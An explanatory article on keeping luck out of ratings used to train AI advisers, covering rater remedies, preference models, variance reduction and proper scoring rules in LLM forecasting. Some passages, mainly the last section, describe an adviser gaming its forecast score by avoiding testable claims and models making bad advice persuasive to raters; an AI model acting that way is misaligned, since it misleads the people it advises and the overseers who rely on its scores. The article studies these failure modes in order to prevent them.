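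The simulator can restart from any morning and replay what follows with the same random draws. The developer can then compare two purchasing decisions under the same demand and the same late deliveries, which removes the effect of luck that affects both equally, but not of luck that affects only one. If the poor gamble succeeded under those draws, it would look better than the safe option every time the developer repeated the replay. The developer would need to compare the options over many different draws.

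Bansal and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, to continue from recorded runs by stronger models, then tested it on a business it had not seen. Given the same instructions, it lost more than $10,000 in 8% of 90-day runs, compared with 25% before training. It also reversed its commitments to protect customers from shortages less often, 1.0 times per run instead of 5.8. Profit rose by $1,489 on average, but the standard error was $1,133, so the true effect could be zero or negative.

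The trained model had fewer large losses but no clear gain in profit. Bansal and colleagues explain that it protected its customers more reliably but kept too little stock early on, and then had to depend on expensive emergency purchases and an increasingly unreliable supplier. One would also expect this result from a model that had learned to hedge.

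## Getting raters to judge the decision rather than the result

Developers can try to keep luck out of ratings by changing what raters see, what question they answer or whom they have to convince. Only hiding the result is certain to stop it from influencing a rating, but raters who can't see it are easier to fool with advice that merely sounds good. The other remedies have had mixed success in trials, and judging decisions side by side made outcome bias worse.

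| Remedy | What the rater sees | What the rater has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the result | The situation, the advice and any known odds | Rate the advice |
| Rating in advance | The same, and later the result | Rate the advice before seeing the result, and perhaps again afterwards |
| Instructions | Everything, including the result | Rate the decision and ignore the result |
| Side-by-side judging | Two decisions and their results | Rate both, or choose the better one |
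| Process accountability | Everything, with or without the result | Rate the advice and defend the reasoning behind the rating |

### Hiding the result

In the earlier example, a rater with a mild outcome bias preferred the poor gamble (a 55% chance of £1,000) to a certain £600 whenever the gamble won, and so taught the adviser to rank the two options in the wrong order. If the developer hides the results, the same rater compares the gamble's expected value of £550 with the certain £600 and prefers the safe option every time.

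Brownback and Kuhn considered letting judges avoid learning the result and having independent third parties judge instead, but neither kept luck from affecting the judgments. A developer therefore has to withhold the result from raters, because they won't avoid it on their own and neutral raters share the bias.

It is hard to get the people who received the advice to judge the decision alone, since they know what happened to them. Someone else can rate a record of the conversation, but may know less about the recipient's circumstances. If a language model is the judge, the developer can leave the result out of the prompt, but a model rating a 2019 recommendation to buy a company's shares may have learned from its training data what the price did next.

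Hiding results from raters also withholds evidence about the adviser's competence. One result is weak evidence, but many together can be strong. A developer can still record the results and use them to check the adviser's long-run performance.

### Rating before the result is known

If the rater scores the advice before seeing the result, luck cannot affect that score. The rater can still report a false claim discovered afterwards.

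Asking people to judge a decision before they learn its result doesn't stop them from changing their judgment afterward because of luck. In Baron and Hershey's card experiment, participants answered both before and after learning the result, and 38 of the 44 who changed their answers put more trust in students who won or less in students who lost. Participants also learned between the two answers which decks the student chose, but that doesn't explain why the changes matched the winnings.

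The developer therefore needs to keep the first score and ask for a reason before accepting a new one. "The adviser said this television had 8K, and it doesn't" is a good reason to lower a score, but "The gamble didn't pay off" is not if the adviser stated the odds correctly.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested a related idea by having language model judges write their criteria once for each question and use them for every pair of answers to it. Two measures of inconsistency fell by 16.1% and 11.0%. The judges saw no later results, so the test shows that their criteria became steadier, but not that outcome bias fell. Steadier criteria can even do harm if the bias remains, because random errors sometimes help a reward model learn the right order, as the earlier calculation showed.

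### Telling raters to ignore the result

Telling raters to judge the decision rather than the result is the easiest remedy, but there is little evidence that it works. Baron and Hershey's first experiment included such a reminder, and the students still showed the bias. Every student got the reminder, so the experiment can't show whether the bias would have been larger without it.

Agreeing with the instruction isn't enough either. Baron and Hershey found the bias in people who said that results should not count, as did Aiyer and colleagues, and raters can't correct for an influence they haven't noticed.

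### Judging decisions side by side

Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, found that raters gave more weight to results when they compared two people's decisions than when they judged one person's alone. Their participants read about someone with fair intentions whose actions turned out badly, someone with selfish intentions whose actions turned out well, or both people together. The researchers had expected the comparison to help, which seems reasonable because it lets the rater see how the reasoning differs.

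Participants who judged two people together gave more weight to the results than those who judged one person alone. This affected how they rewarded and punished the two people, and how much they valued dealing with them again. The same thing happened when participants recommended how to allocate funds to investment managers. In the last of the five experiments, drawing attention to intentions before revealing the results helped participants who judged two people together. That supports rating decisions before the results are known more than it supports rating them side by side.

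Critics have accused Francesca Gino, one of the paper's four authors, of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her co-authors record who handled the data for their joint papers, the other three say she took no part in collecting the data for any of these five experiments.

Side-by-side judging does help in some settings. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias: Joint Versus Separate Evaluation*, Bohnet, Geen and Bazerman (2016) found that people who compared job candidates side by side were more likely to focus on individual performance, while those who evaluated them separately were more likely to rely on gender stereotypes. A comparison may draw attention to whatever is easiest to compare, which was performance in the hiring study, where it should count, but probably the result in the experiments by Sezer and colleagues.

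This is a problem for training on hindsight labels, because raters in RLHF usually choose between two answers. If each answer comes with a result, they are judging side by side, which increased the bias in the experiments. But the experiments were about judging intentions, and an adviser with good intentions can still recommend the poor gamble, so the effect might differ when raters judge decision quality.

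Showing raters the same decision with two different results might work better. For the physician's bypass decision, the gap in ratings was smaller among Baron and Hershey's students, who rated both versions, than among Aiyer and colleagues' participants, who saw only one. The samples differed in other ways, but many of the students gave both versions the same answer. A developer with a simulator could show a rater the same advice succeeding and failing, making it obvious that only luck had changed.

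### Making people answerable for their reasoning

People under process accountability expect to justify how they reached a judgment, while people under outcome accountability expect others to assess them by how things turned out. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, studied people whose investment was doing badly and who could now invest more. Those under process accountability committed less to the failing investment than those under outcome accountability.

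Later reviews were more cautious. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, concluded that accountability encourages careful thinking only under certain conditions, such as when people don't know what their audience wants to hear. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, likewise described conditions under which accountability makes probability estimates more accurate. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, reviewed experiments that favour process accountability and pointed out what those experiments overlook.

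Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters who answered for their process did worse than those who answered for their outcomes. The difference in their error scores (0.098) was about as large as the benefit of working in a team (0.095). Forecasters who answered for both fell in between, and their disadvantage of 0.037 relative to the outcome group was too small to distinguish clearly from chance.

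Scoring forecasters on outcomes does not conflict with the case against outcome bias. A forecaster in a tournament answers many questions, so good and bad luck largely cancel out, and a proper scoring rule rewards stating the true probability. A rater who sees one result of one piece of advice has neither advantage. Forecasters can also follow recommended methods faithfully and still be wrong, and the same could happen to an adviser trained only on ratings of its reasoning.

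Accountability of any kind may not help when luck plays a large part. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral thesis, reports that accountability generally did not improve performance on highly random tasks and sometimes worsened it. The investors studied by Simonson and Staw and the forecasters studied by Chang and colleagues were making their own decisions, whereas a rater judges someone else's. Asking raters to defend their ratings to a reviewer is therefore a plausible but untested extension of these studies.

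### Comparing rewards or comparing choices

A developer must also assume something about how raters choose between two pieces of behaviour, because the reward model learns by working backwards from their choices. Knox and colleagues compared two such assumptions. In the partial-return model, raters compare the rewards that each piece of behaviour received while they watched:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rewards received in A − rewards received in B))

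In the regret model, they compare how far the expected value of each choice fell short of the best available:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(regret of B − regret of A))

Both expected values assume the best possible decisions afterwards. If the behaviour includes several choices, the formula adds up their regrets.

The two models disagree about the three offers in the earlier example, where the regret is zero for the good gamble, £100 for the safe option and £150 for the poor gamble. Counting money in units of £100, the formulas give these chances that a rater prefers each gamble to the safe option:

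| Model | Good gamble preferred | Poor gamble preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return, if the gamble pays | 98% | 98% |
| Partial return, if it does not pay | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Partial return, average over luck | 69% | 54% |
| Regret, whatever the result | 73% | 38% |

Raters who follow the partial-return model therefore teach the adviser to recommend the poor gamble over the safe option, while those who follow the regret model teach it the correct order. The unit of money affects the result because it sets how consistent the raters are. When money is measured in units of £1,000, the partial-return average for the poor gamble falls to 49%, and the order is correct only because the raters make so many random errors.

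Knox and colleagues derived the regret formula from a simpler one that works when nothing depends on chance. The simpler formula subtracts what the person actually received from the value of the best choice. For the poor gamble, this gives £700 − £1,000 = −£300 if it pays and £700 if it does not, so a lucky bad choice looks better than the best one. They correct this by adding the effect of luck on the result, which is +£450 or −£550 here:

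- If the gamble pays: −£300 + £450 = £150
- If it does not: £700 − £550 = £150

The two models make identical predictions if chance plays no part and both pieces of behaviour start in the same situation and run to the end of the task. Even without chance, their predictions can differ when raters see only part of a task. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall. The car has lost nothing yet, so the partial-return model predicts that raters will prefer it to a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The regret model predicts that they will prefer the escape.

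They also proved that a developer with unlimited comparisons from raters who follow the regret model can find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Comparisons based on partial return do not always allow this.

Raters can follow the regret model only if they can recognise the best choice, which Knox and colleagues expect to be harder for raters with less expertise. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that raters may not know the best policy. They suggest that raters instead consider the rewards so far and how well the policy they are watching would probably do from there. This is easier to judge, but over several steps both the rewards and the situation the policy has reached depend partly on luck.

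### Steering raters towards one model

If raters don't naturally follow the model a developer assumes, the developer can try to change how they judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple game. A delivery vehicle moves around a grid, losing a point for each move and gaining one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned the rules, then compared pairs of short paths.

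The researchers tried showing participants the calculated regret or partial return of each path, teaching them to calculate it themselves, and only changing the question. For partial return, the new question was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and for regret it was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Control groups saw no scores, had no such training and, in the wording test, answered "Which path do you prefer?" The table shows how often people's choices matched the intended model when the game contained no chance:

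| What changed | People | Matched partial return (control → changed) | Matched regret (control → changed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on display | 124 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 30 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training in one game, test in another | 30 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Wording of the question | 27 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the scores had a large effect, even though nobody told participants to use them. But the developer must already know the true rewards to display them, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. Training moved people's choices towards regret by only 6.6 percentage points, partly because most of their choices already matched it, and the effect disappeared in a new game.

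Participants seem to have found regret convincing but hard to use. In the test with a new game, those trained on regret agreed more with what they had learned than those trained on partial return (6.6 against 4.8 on a seven-point scale). But they felt less able to calculate their measure (4.6 against 6.0) and found it harder to concentrate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that raters could learn to judge regret by intuition instead of calculating it.

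Only one experiment included chance, and it tested only the wording of the question. The researchers added tunnels that moved the vehicle to another tunnel at random. Entering a tunnel was a good decision far from the destination and a bad one close to it, wherever the vehicle came out. Asking which path reflected better decision-making should have led people to ignore where the vehicle came out. Instead, the share of choices that matched regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant with ten people in each group.

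The researchers also asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", intending people to count both the points and the vehicle's final position, including any luck. Agreement with that standard rose only from 67.8% to 69.4%. By a different statistical measure, the question unintentionally moved people significantly towards regret. A developer can't safely guess from a question's wording how raters will treat luck.

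The successful training doesn't fill this gap, because it taught participants the simpler regret formula, which is correct only when chance plays no part in the outcome. If they applied it to the poor gamble, they would treat a lucky win as an excellent decision. Raters of uncertain advice would need to learn the full formula, which nobody in these experiments learned.

### When advice only sounds good

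The main objection to all these remedies is that a rater who ignores results has to rely on the advice itself, and an adviser can learn to make bad advice persuasive. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, people rated an honest adviser and a misleading one almost the same until they learned what they had bought.

Language models can make a similar mistake when they act as judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) compared GPT-4o's marks with human examiners' marks for several models' answers in a Polish legal qualifying exam. GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it marked every answer higher than the examiners did. It put the best and worst answers only 5 points apart, while the examiners put two of the models 29 points apart. GPT-4o and the examiners broadly agreed about style and language, but GPT-4o missed many of the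 legal and logical weaknesses the examiners found.

*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (Atkinson, 2026) reports a case closer to advice. Several systems recommended whether a university should contact struggling students, and how. Atkinson compared their recommendations with a fixed rule and also had an automatic judge score them without that rule. The judge gave 0.82 to the system that matched the rule least often (56% of the time on average) and 0.74 to the next-worst system, which matched it 65% of the time. However, it gave its highest score to one of the systems that followed the rule most closely.

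The study is weak evidence for the objection. It covers one task and one automatic judge, and Atkinson, who works for a company, was testing a system he designed against alternatives. Some of its figures also contradict each other. For one system, a table gives 90% agreement with the rule on day 56 of the course, but according to the text, the system recommended action for 73.5% of students and the rule for only 29.9%. With a gap of 43.6 percentage points, they can have agreed on at most 56.4% of students.

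The rule is also a doubtful standard. It depends mainly on marks, activity and late work, and partly on each student's final result. It does not measure whether contacting the student would have helped, so a system that departed from it might sometimes have given better advice.

A different judge might also have ranked the systems differently. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) had five language models compare answers from nine systems and checked the resulting rankings against human votes. Of the 36 possible pairs of systems, two judges each ordered two pairs differently from people, two each ordered six differently, and one ordered 15 differently. The human votes were also judgments of answers, so a judge that agrees with them may share people's weakness for persuasive advice.

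People can also misjudge advice when nobody is trying to persuade them, as Baron and Hershey's students did with the useless X-ray. Showing them the result did not correct their judgment, and hiding it would not have either.

A developer can partly answer the objection by showing raters the relevant facts but not how chance turned out. A rater who had the television's specifications could have caught the false claim about 8K before anyone bought it. For a gamble, the developer could show the rater independently checked odds instead of the adviser's account of them. This doesn't work when nobody can check a claim until the advice has been followed, as with a promise that a new employer will treat someone well, and the result may be the only evidence against a persuasive adviser.

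## Combining judgments made before and after the result

A rating made before the result can't reward luck, but a result can expose advice that only sounded good. A developer can use both the rating and the result by subtracting the effect of luck, averaging many results, weighting each source by its precision, correcting raters in bulk or scoring the adviser's own forecasts. These methods work best when the developer knows the odds or has hundreds of similar cases, and for advice about a job or an operation the developer often has neither.

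### Subtracting visible luck

Suppose an adviser recommends a share portfolio that loses 10% in a year when the whole market loses 12%. The loss makes the advice look poor, but the portfolio did two percentage points better than the market. Statisticians call the general method control variates. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give its formula, which in words is:

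adjusted result = result − c × (observed event − its expected value)

If the market's expected gain was 6% and the portfolio moves in step with the market (c = 1), the adjusted return is −10 − (−12 − 6) = 8%. The term in brackets averages zero, so the adjustment doesn't change the portfolio's average return for any fixed c, but a good choice of c removes more luck. If the correlation between portfolio and market is 0.9, the best c removes 81% of the variance, and the developer needs only about a fifth as many results for the same precision.

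Poker researchers have developed this method in detail because it takes a very long time to tell skill from luck in poker. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a match in which the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. Claudico lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, but the result was on the edge of statistical significance.

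Their method, AIVAT, starts with a rough estimate of how much a player's position is worth after each card the dealer might deal. It then adds a correction for the card that came:

correction = average estimated value over all possible cards − estimated value after the actual card

For example, if the estimate for a pair of aces is +10 chips and the average hand is worth nothing, a player who wins 12 chips with aces gets credit for 2. Even if the estimate for aces is wrong, the correction averages zero over all deals because the odds of every card are known, so a poor estimate leaves more luck in the score but does not bias it. AIVAT also corrects for random choices by any player whose strategy the researchers know.

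In a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation of the score from 25.96 chips to 8.10, so a researcher needs about a tenth as many hands. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests language models at poker, uses a version that makes 5,000 hands about as informative as 150,000 without it. Kim and Sandholm recall that the program Pluribus lost money overall in an experiment against human players, although AIVAT showed it was the stronger player.

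Burch and colleagues value unbiased scores partly because a player can't improve them by changing strategy to suit the measure. This matters even more in training, where an adviser learns whatever raises its score.

The developer must choose the adjustment before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm showed why by deliberately fitting the value estimates to recorded hands from the Pluribus experiment. With one set of estimates, all 14 players appeared to win at about 20 times the rate that poker players call immense, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With other sets, the same player could appear to be a highly significant winner or loser. A company could mislead itself in the same way if it looked at the returns before choosing which market index to compare its advice with.

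### Events the advice did not influence

Outside card games, a developer seldom knows the odds of each event. They can instead compare the result with a baseline that takes later events into account. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with a girl called Alice, who is learning football and joins a game with strangers. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and scores the winning goal. Ordinary training would make everything Alice did more likely, because her team had seemed to have an even chance and won. If the baseline includes how good Megan is, the win was almost certain and teaches Alice almost nothing:

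learning signal = result − average result in this situation, given the later events

Mesnard and colleagues prove that this signal is unbiased if the later events are independent of the action, given the situation in which the agent acted. They also prove that it varies no more than the signal from an ordinary baseline. For an adviser, the amount the developer subtracts must have the same average whatever the adviser recommends.

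Suppose, in the earlier example with three offers, that a single draw from 1 to 100 settles both gambles. The good gamble pays £1,000 on any number up to 70, the poor gamble pays £1,000 on any number up to 55, and the safe option always pays £600. The adviser recommends each offer equally often, and the baseline is the average of what all three would have paid on that draw.

| Draw | Baseline | Signal for good gamble | Signal for safe option | Signal for poor gamble |
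|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 55 | £867 | +£133 | −£267 | +£133 |
| 56 to 70 | £533 | +£467 | +£67 | −£533 |
| 71 to 100 | £200 | −£200 | +£400 | −£200 |
| Average over draws | £617 | +£83 | −£17 | −£67 |

The averages preserve the true differences between the offers, and the mean squared signal is 56% smaller than with a fixed baseline of £617. The safe option gets a lower score when the gambles would have won, much as it did from Baron and Hershey's students. Here its average score is still correct, because it also gets a higher score when the gambles would have lost.

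The method fails if the advice influenced the event. Suppose an adviser recommends a job at a start-up that then goes bankrupt. If the developer treats the bankruptcy as bad luck unrelated to the advice, the baseline falls to what people usually earn after their employer fails, and the adviser escapes blame for recommending a risky employer. In the extreme case, the baseline contains enough information about the action to explain the whole result, so the learning signal is zero and the agent learns that nothing it does matters. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness.

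To prevent this, they train one network to guess the action from the later information and another to remove whatever makes the guess easier. They tested the method on a task in which an agent must pick up a key that later opens a door for a reward of 1. In between, it collects ten apples, which are worth either 1 or 10 each, depending on luck. Ordinary training needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, and the new method learned much faster. But in a simpler task with very little luck, it did worse than ordinary training because it attributed some of the agent's own effect to chance.

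Economists use the informativeness principle to decide what belongs in such an adjustment. Holmström's *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016) states that an extra signal is valuable if and only if it adds information about what the agent did, given the signals already in use. His *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) showed that even very imperfect information of this kind can improve a contract. The market's return therefore belongs in the assessment of a portfolio, even though the adviser doesn't control it, because it helps to show how much of the result was luck.

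The principle also shows when to ignore part of a result. In Holmström's example, a householder can make a burglary less likely but can't affect how much the burglar takes, so the insurer should make the householder pay the same fixed amount after any burglary. Similarly, if advice affects only whether a project fails, the size of the failure shouldn't change the adviser's score.

Employers filter luck out of contracts largely because employees dislike risky pay. In training a model, luck is a problem mainly because the developer needs more data to average it out.

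Holmström also warns against filtering out too much. Oil prices are outside an oil executive's control, but removing their whole effect from pay would distort investment, because executives ought to respond to them. An adviser that finds good evidence of a coming market fall and recommends cash deserves credit when the fall comes. If the developer counts the whole fall as luck, the adviser has no incentive to look for such evidence.

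### Averaging over many results

A developer who cannot observe luck directly can average it out. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of results:

error of the average = standard deviation of one result ÷ √(number of results)

The poor gamble is worth £50 less than the safe option on average, and its individual results have a standard deviation of about £497. The table shows how often the gamble would still look better.

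| Results averaged | Chance that the poor gamble looks better than £600 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.1% |

The rater should therefore see the average, or a summary such as "this worked in 550 of 1,000 cases", rather than one result picked from the thousand. Holmström notes that if results follow a normal distribution with a known variance, their average contains all their information about an agent's effort. In that case, the rater would learn nothing more from seeing the most dramatic failure, and might well give it too much weight.

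The results can come from real cases, as in ESPER, which labels each case with the average return of similar ones. The developer then has to decide which cases are similar. If an adviser recommends start-ups mainly to people with large savings, those people may do well partly because they could afford to wait for a good offer. Their average return would then overstate how much the advice helped.

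Simulation avoids this problem because a developer can try every option on the same person, as many times as needed. If the simulator is a language model, Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of its prompt so that what the adviser told the user can't affect the simulated result.

The adviser can still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. Averaging over more simulations removes the luck but does not correct a simulator that overstates the odds of the poor gamble, so the adviser becomes more consistently wrong. The optimizer's curse makes this problem worse when there are many options.

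A developer can check the simulator against real results. With about 400 real results of the poor gamble, the developer could estimate its 55% chance to within roughly 2.5 percentage points (one standard error), which is precise enough to detect the error in a simulator that used 65%. But a developer who has 400 real results for every kind of advice may not need the simulator.

### Weighting ratings and results by their precision

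Most developers will have a rating and one result for each piece of advice. If both are correct on average and their errors are independent, the best combination gives each a weight in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. Suppose a rater estimates the value of the good gamble before the result, with a typical error of £100. One result varies by about £458. Then

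weight of the result = 100² ÷ (100² + 458²) = 0.045

The result should get about 4.5% of the weight and the rating 95.5%. A win and a loss differ by £1,000, so the combined label should be only £45 higher after a win than after a loss. Including the result lowers the typical error only from £100 to £98. It takes 21 results to match the precision of one such rating.

Giving the result this weight is not outcome bias, because the rater was unsure how good the gamble was and the result is weak evidence about that. If the rater knew the odds exactly, the rating would have no error and the result would get no weight. Marginal Revolution's *The Performance Pay Nobel* (2016) describes the same idea for wages, with one bonus for output and another for a supervisor's evaluation:

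wage = base + (weight on output × output) + (weight on evaluation × evaluation)

The calculation changes if raters share a bias. Suppose they all overrate or all underrate this kind of advice by the same amount, and the developer knows the bias's rough size but not its direction. Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of raters' random errors but leaves the shared bias, while collecting more results keeps reducing the effect of luck.

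| Shared bias of raters | Weight of one result against one rating | Weight of 100 results against 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| £100 | 8.7% | 83% |
| £200 | 19% | 95% |

A developer with only a few cases should rely mostly on ratings, even if the raters are somewhat biased. A developer with many cases and biased raters should rely mostly on the results. Bias can be hard to detect, however, because comparing raters with one another reveals their random errors but not an error they all share.

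Suppose instead that the rater has already seen the result, and that the rating includes 20% of the luck, as in the earlier calculations with b = 0.2. The rating is then £200 higher after a win than after a loss, more than four times the difference there should be. Adding the result again would count the same luck twice. The best weight for the result is now about −0.16, because the developer has to remove some of the luck that the rater included. Even with that weight, the typical error is £121, compared with £98 for a rating made before the result and then combined with it. A developer who intends to combine the two should collect the rating before the rater sees the result.

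Precision can also differ from case to case. Kim and Sandholm gave less weight to poker hands whose value estimates were uncertain, and needed up to 43% fewer hands to reach a conclusion. They warn that this weighting can introduce bias. If an adviser does worst in the cases that are hardest to assess, giving those cases less weight makes the adviser look better than it is.

### Correcting raters with results in bulk

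Results can show that raters are biased without affecting the grade of the advice they came from. A developer could do this in four steps:

1. Raters estimate the value of each piece of advice before anyone knows the result.
2. The developer groups past cases by type of advice and compares the average rating in each group with the average result.
3. The developer adds the difference to every new rating in that group.
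4. Each new piece of advice keeps its corrected rating, whatever its own result turns out to be.

As a formula, this is

corrected rating = rating + (average past result − average past rating)

Suppose raters value poor gambles at £650 on average, and 400 past results average £550. The developer subtracts £100 from each new rating of such a gamble. The corrected rating is about £550 whether the gamble goes on to win or lose, so outcome bias can't affect it. The average of the 400 results has a standard error of about £25, so the £100 gap is large enough to show that the raters were too optimistic.

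The correction for a case must come from other cases. If the developer included the case being graded, a win would raise that case's label by £2.50 compared with a loss in a group of 400, and by £250 in a group of four.

The developer also needs to put kinds of advice that raters misjudge differently into separate groups. Suppose raters value the poor gamble at £650, which is £100 too high, and correctly value the safe option at £600. If one group contained equal numbers of each, the correction would be −£50 for both, and the gamble would still lead by £50. Separate corrections of −£100 for the gamble and zero for the safe option would put the safe option first.

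This procedure can't detect differences that the ratings and groups don't capture. If raters give the same mark to a sound recommendation and a persuasive bad one, both get the same correction. Training can also make an old correction wrong. If the adviser learns a new way to impress raters, they will overrate its advice by more than before, and the developer won't find out until new results arrive.

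### Scoring stated probabilities

An adviser can also judge its own advice before the result is known, by stating how likely the advice is to succeed. The developer then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, under which stating the true probability gives the best average score. With the Brier score, described earlier, a forecast of 70% for the good gamble gets a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09 when the gamble pays and 0.7² = 0.49 when it does not.

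The larger penalty after a failure looks like outcome bias, but the adviser can't lower its average penalty by stating anything else. If p is the stated probability and q the true one,

average penalty = q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term comes from luck and doesn't depend on what the adviser states. The second is the adviser's own error, which is zero only if the forecast is right.

A reward for picking the more likely result lacks this property. If the adviser gets 1 for a correct pick and 0 otherwise, it earns the same whether it is 51% or 99% confident. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that such training produces overconfident models and describes a reward that avoids this. The model picks a result at random according to its own probabilities, and the developer subtracts the probability of that pick from the reward. If a model puts the good gamble's chance at 90%, picking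 "it pays" earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average, and picking "it does not pay" earns 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2. Training therefore lowers the model's estimate from 90% to 70%. On average, this has the same effect as training on the Brier score.

A proper score can also lose its advantage inside the training method. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, has a model answer each question several times and rewards each answer by how far it beats the group's average. The standard version then divides by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose the true chance is 70% and the model's two answers are 70% and 90%:

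- If the event happens, the 90% forecast has the lower penalty, by 0.08.
- If it does not, the 70% forecast has the lower penalty, by 0.32.

Over many such events, the 70% forecast scores better on average, because 0.3 × 0.32 is more than 0.7 × 0.08. But dividing by the spread makes both differences the same size, so the 90% forecast comes out ahead by winning seven times out of ten, and the model learns to be overconfident. Comparisons between two single results are misleading because they lose the same information. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting the group's average does not harm the incentive, but dividing by the spread can distort it. With more than two possible results, the distortion can also make forecasts too cautious.

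### Language models trained on real events

Several teams have trained language models this way on events whose results are now known. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 real questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and 100,000 questions that a program had generated. They gave the model news headlines from before the forecast date, and it produced a probability.

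In practice, after standard GRPO training, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division by spread, the figure was 7.9%, though the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The team also let the model see each question only once, because a second pass would teach it what had happened instead of how to forecast.

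In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 questions about news events. Ye and colleagues let a model, GLM-4.5-Air, search for its own evidence. The model forecast the same event on several dates, so they could grade several forecasts against one result. The table gives the average Brier penalties.

| Model and test | Before training | After training | For comparison |
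|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, 1,265 Polymarket questions | 0.215 | 0.190 | Market prices: 0.151 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 965 news questions | 0.186 | 0.165 | Always stating the average rate of 28.5%: 0.204 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Forecast-Dojo benchmark | 0.731 | 0.626 | Equal chances for every answer: 0.771 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, FutureX benchmark | 0.612 | 0.528 | Equal chances for every answer: 0.680 |

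The scores in the last two rows are sums of the errors over all possible answers, so they are not comparable with those in the first two. The 0.190 comes from combining seven forecasts for each question.

Training improved the forecasts in every case, although luck decided many of the individual results. In the study with GPT-OSS-120B, it also brought the stated probabilities closer to the actual frequencies. The average gap fell from 11 percentage points to 5.7 after training on the Brier score and to 4.3 after training on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely. In theory both rules have the same best answer, so the difference must come from how the model learns, and perhaps partly from chance, because the main comparison used one training run for each rule. This study and the Polymarket one both have lead authors who work for Lightning Rod Labs, a company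 whose software generates such questions.

*FutureWorld* (2026) reports training on live questions, whose results nobody knows when the model answers. After eight consecutive days of this training, an agent rewarded with the Brier score made better forecasts on a fixed set of 500 questions.

Ye and colleagues divide the avoidable part of the penalty into two gaps. A forecaster may fail to find evidence that was available at the time, or find it and state the wrong probability. Training narrowed both gaps. This division would also be useful for an adviser, because people judging its advice ex ante should hold it responsible for facts it could have looked up, but not for facts that didn't yet exist.

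These results come from thousands of public questions with clear answers that mostly arrived within weeks or months. A person's question about a job has no market price, and "did it work out?" has no agreed definition. Training on results may also cause problems even when the score is proper. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a forecast for matching one result can teach a model to write reasons that rationalise that result.

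A developer could remove the effect of luck by comparing forecasts with market prices instead of results. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats prices as the best available stand-in for the unknown true probability. If the price implies 65% when the true chance is 70%, the forecaster learns a small error but is never penalized for bad luck. It also learns little beyond what market prices already reflect.

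### Why a good forecast is not yet good advice

The right choice between the good gamble and the safe £600 depends on how much someone dislikes risk, as well as on the gamble's 70% chance. The same forecast can therefore support opposite advice to different people, and its Brier score is the same in both cases.

The score also doesn't reflect whether an error would change the person's choice. For a person who values each pound equally, the gamble is better than £600 whenever its chance is above 60%. A forecast of 58% adds only 0.014 to the average penalty, but it leads the person to take the £600 and lose £100 on average. A forecast of 95% adds 0.063, more than four times as much, but the person still chooses the gamble.

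Even professional bettors need a separate rule for acting on forecasts. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) starts from the puzzle that forecasters can be more accurate than a market and still lose money, and offers a betting strategy that turns accuracy into profit. An adviser would need a similar rule for each person, based on what that person wants and how much loss they can bear.

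Rewarding an adviser only for the accuracy of its forecasts could also lead it to choose easy ones. If the developer scores only forecasts about the option that the person takes, the adviser does best by recommending the certain £600. It can also avoid being tested by claiming that the good gamble has only a 10% chance of winning, because nobody will then take the gamble and find out that the forecast was wrong.

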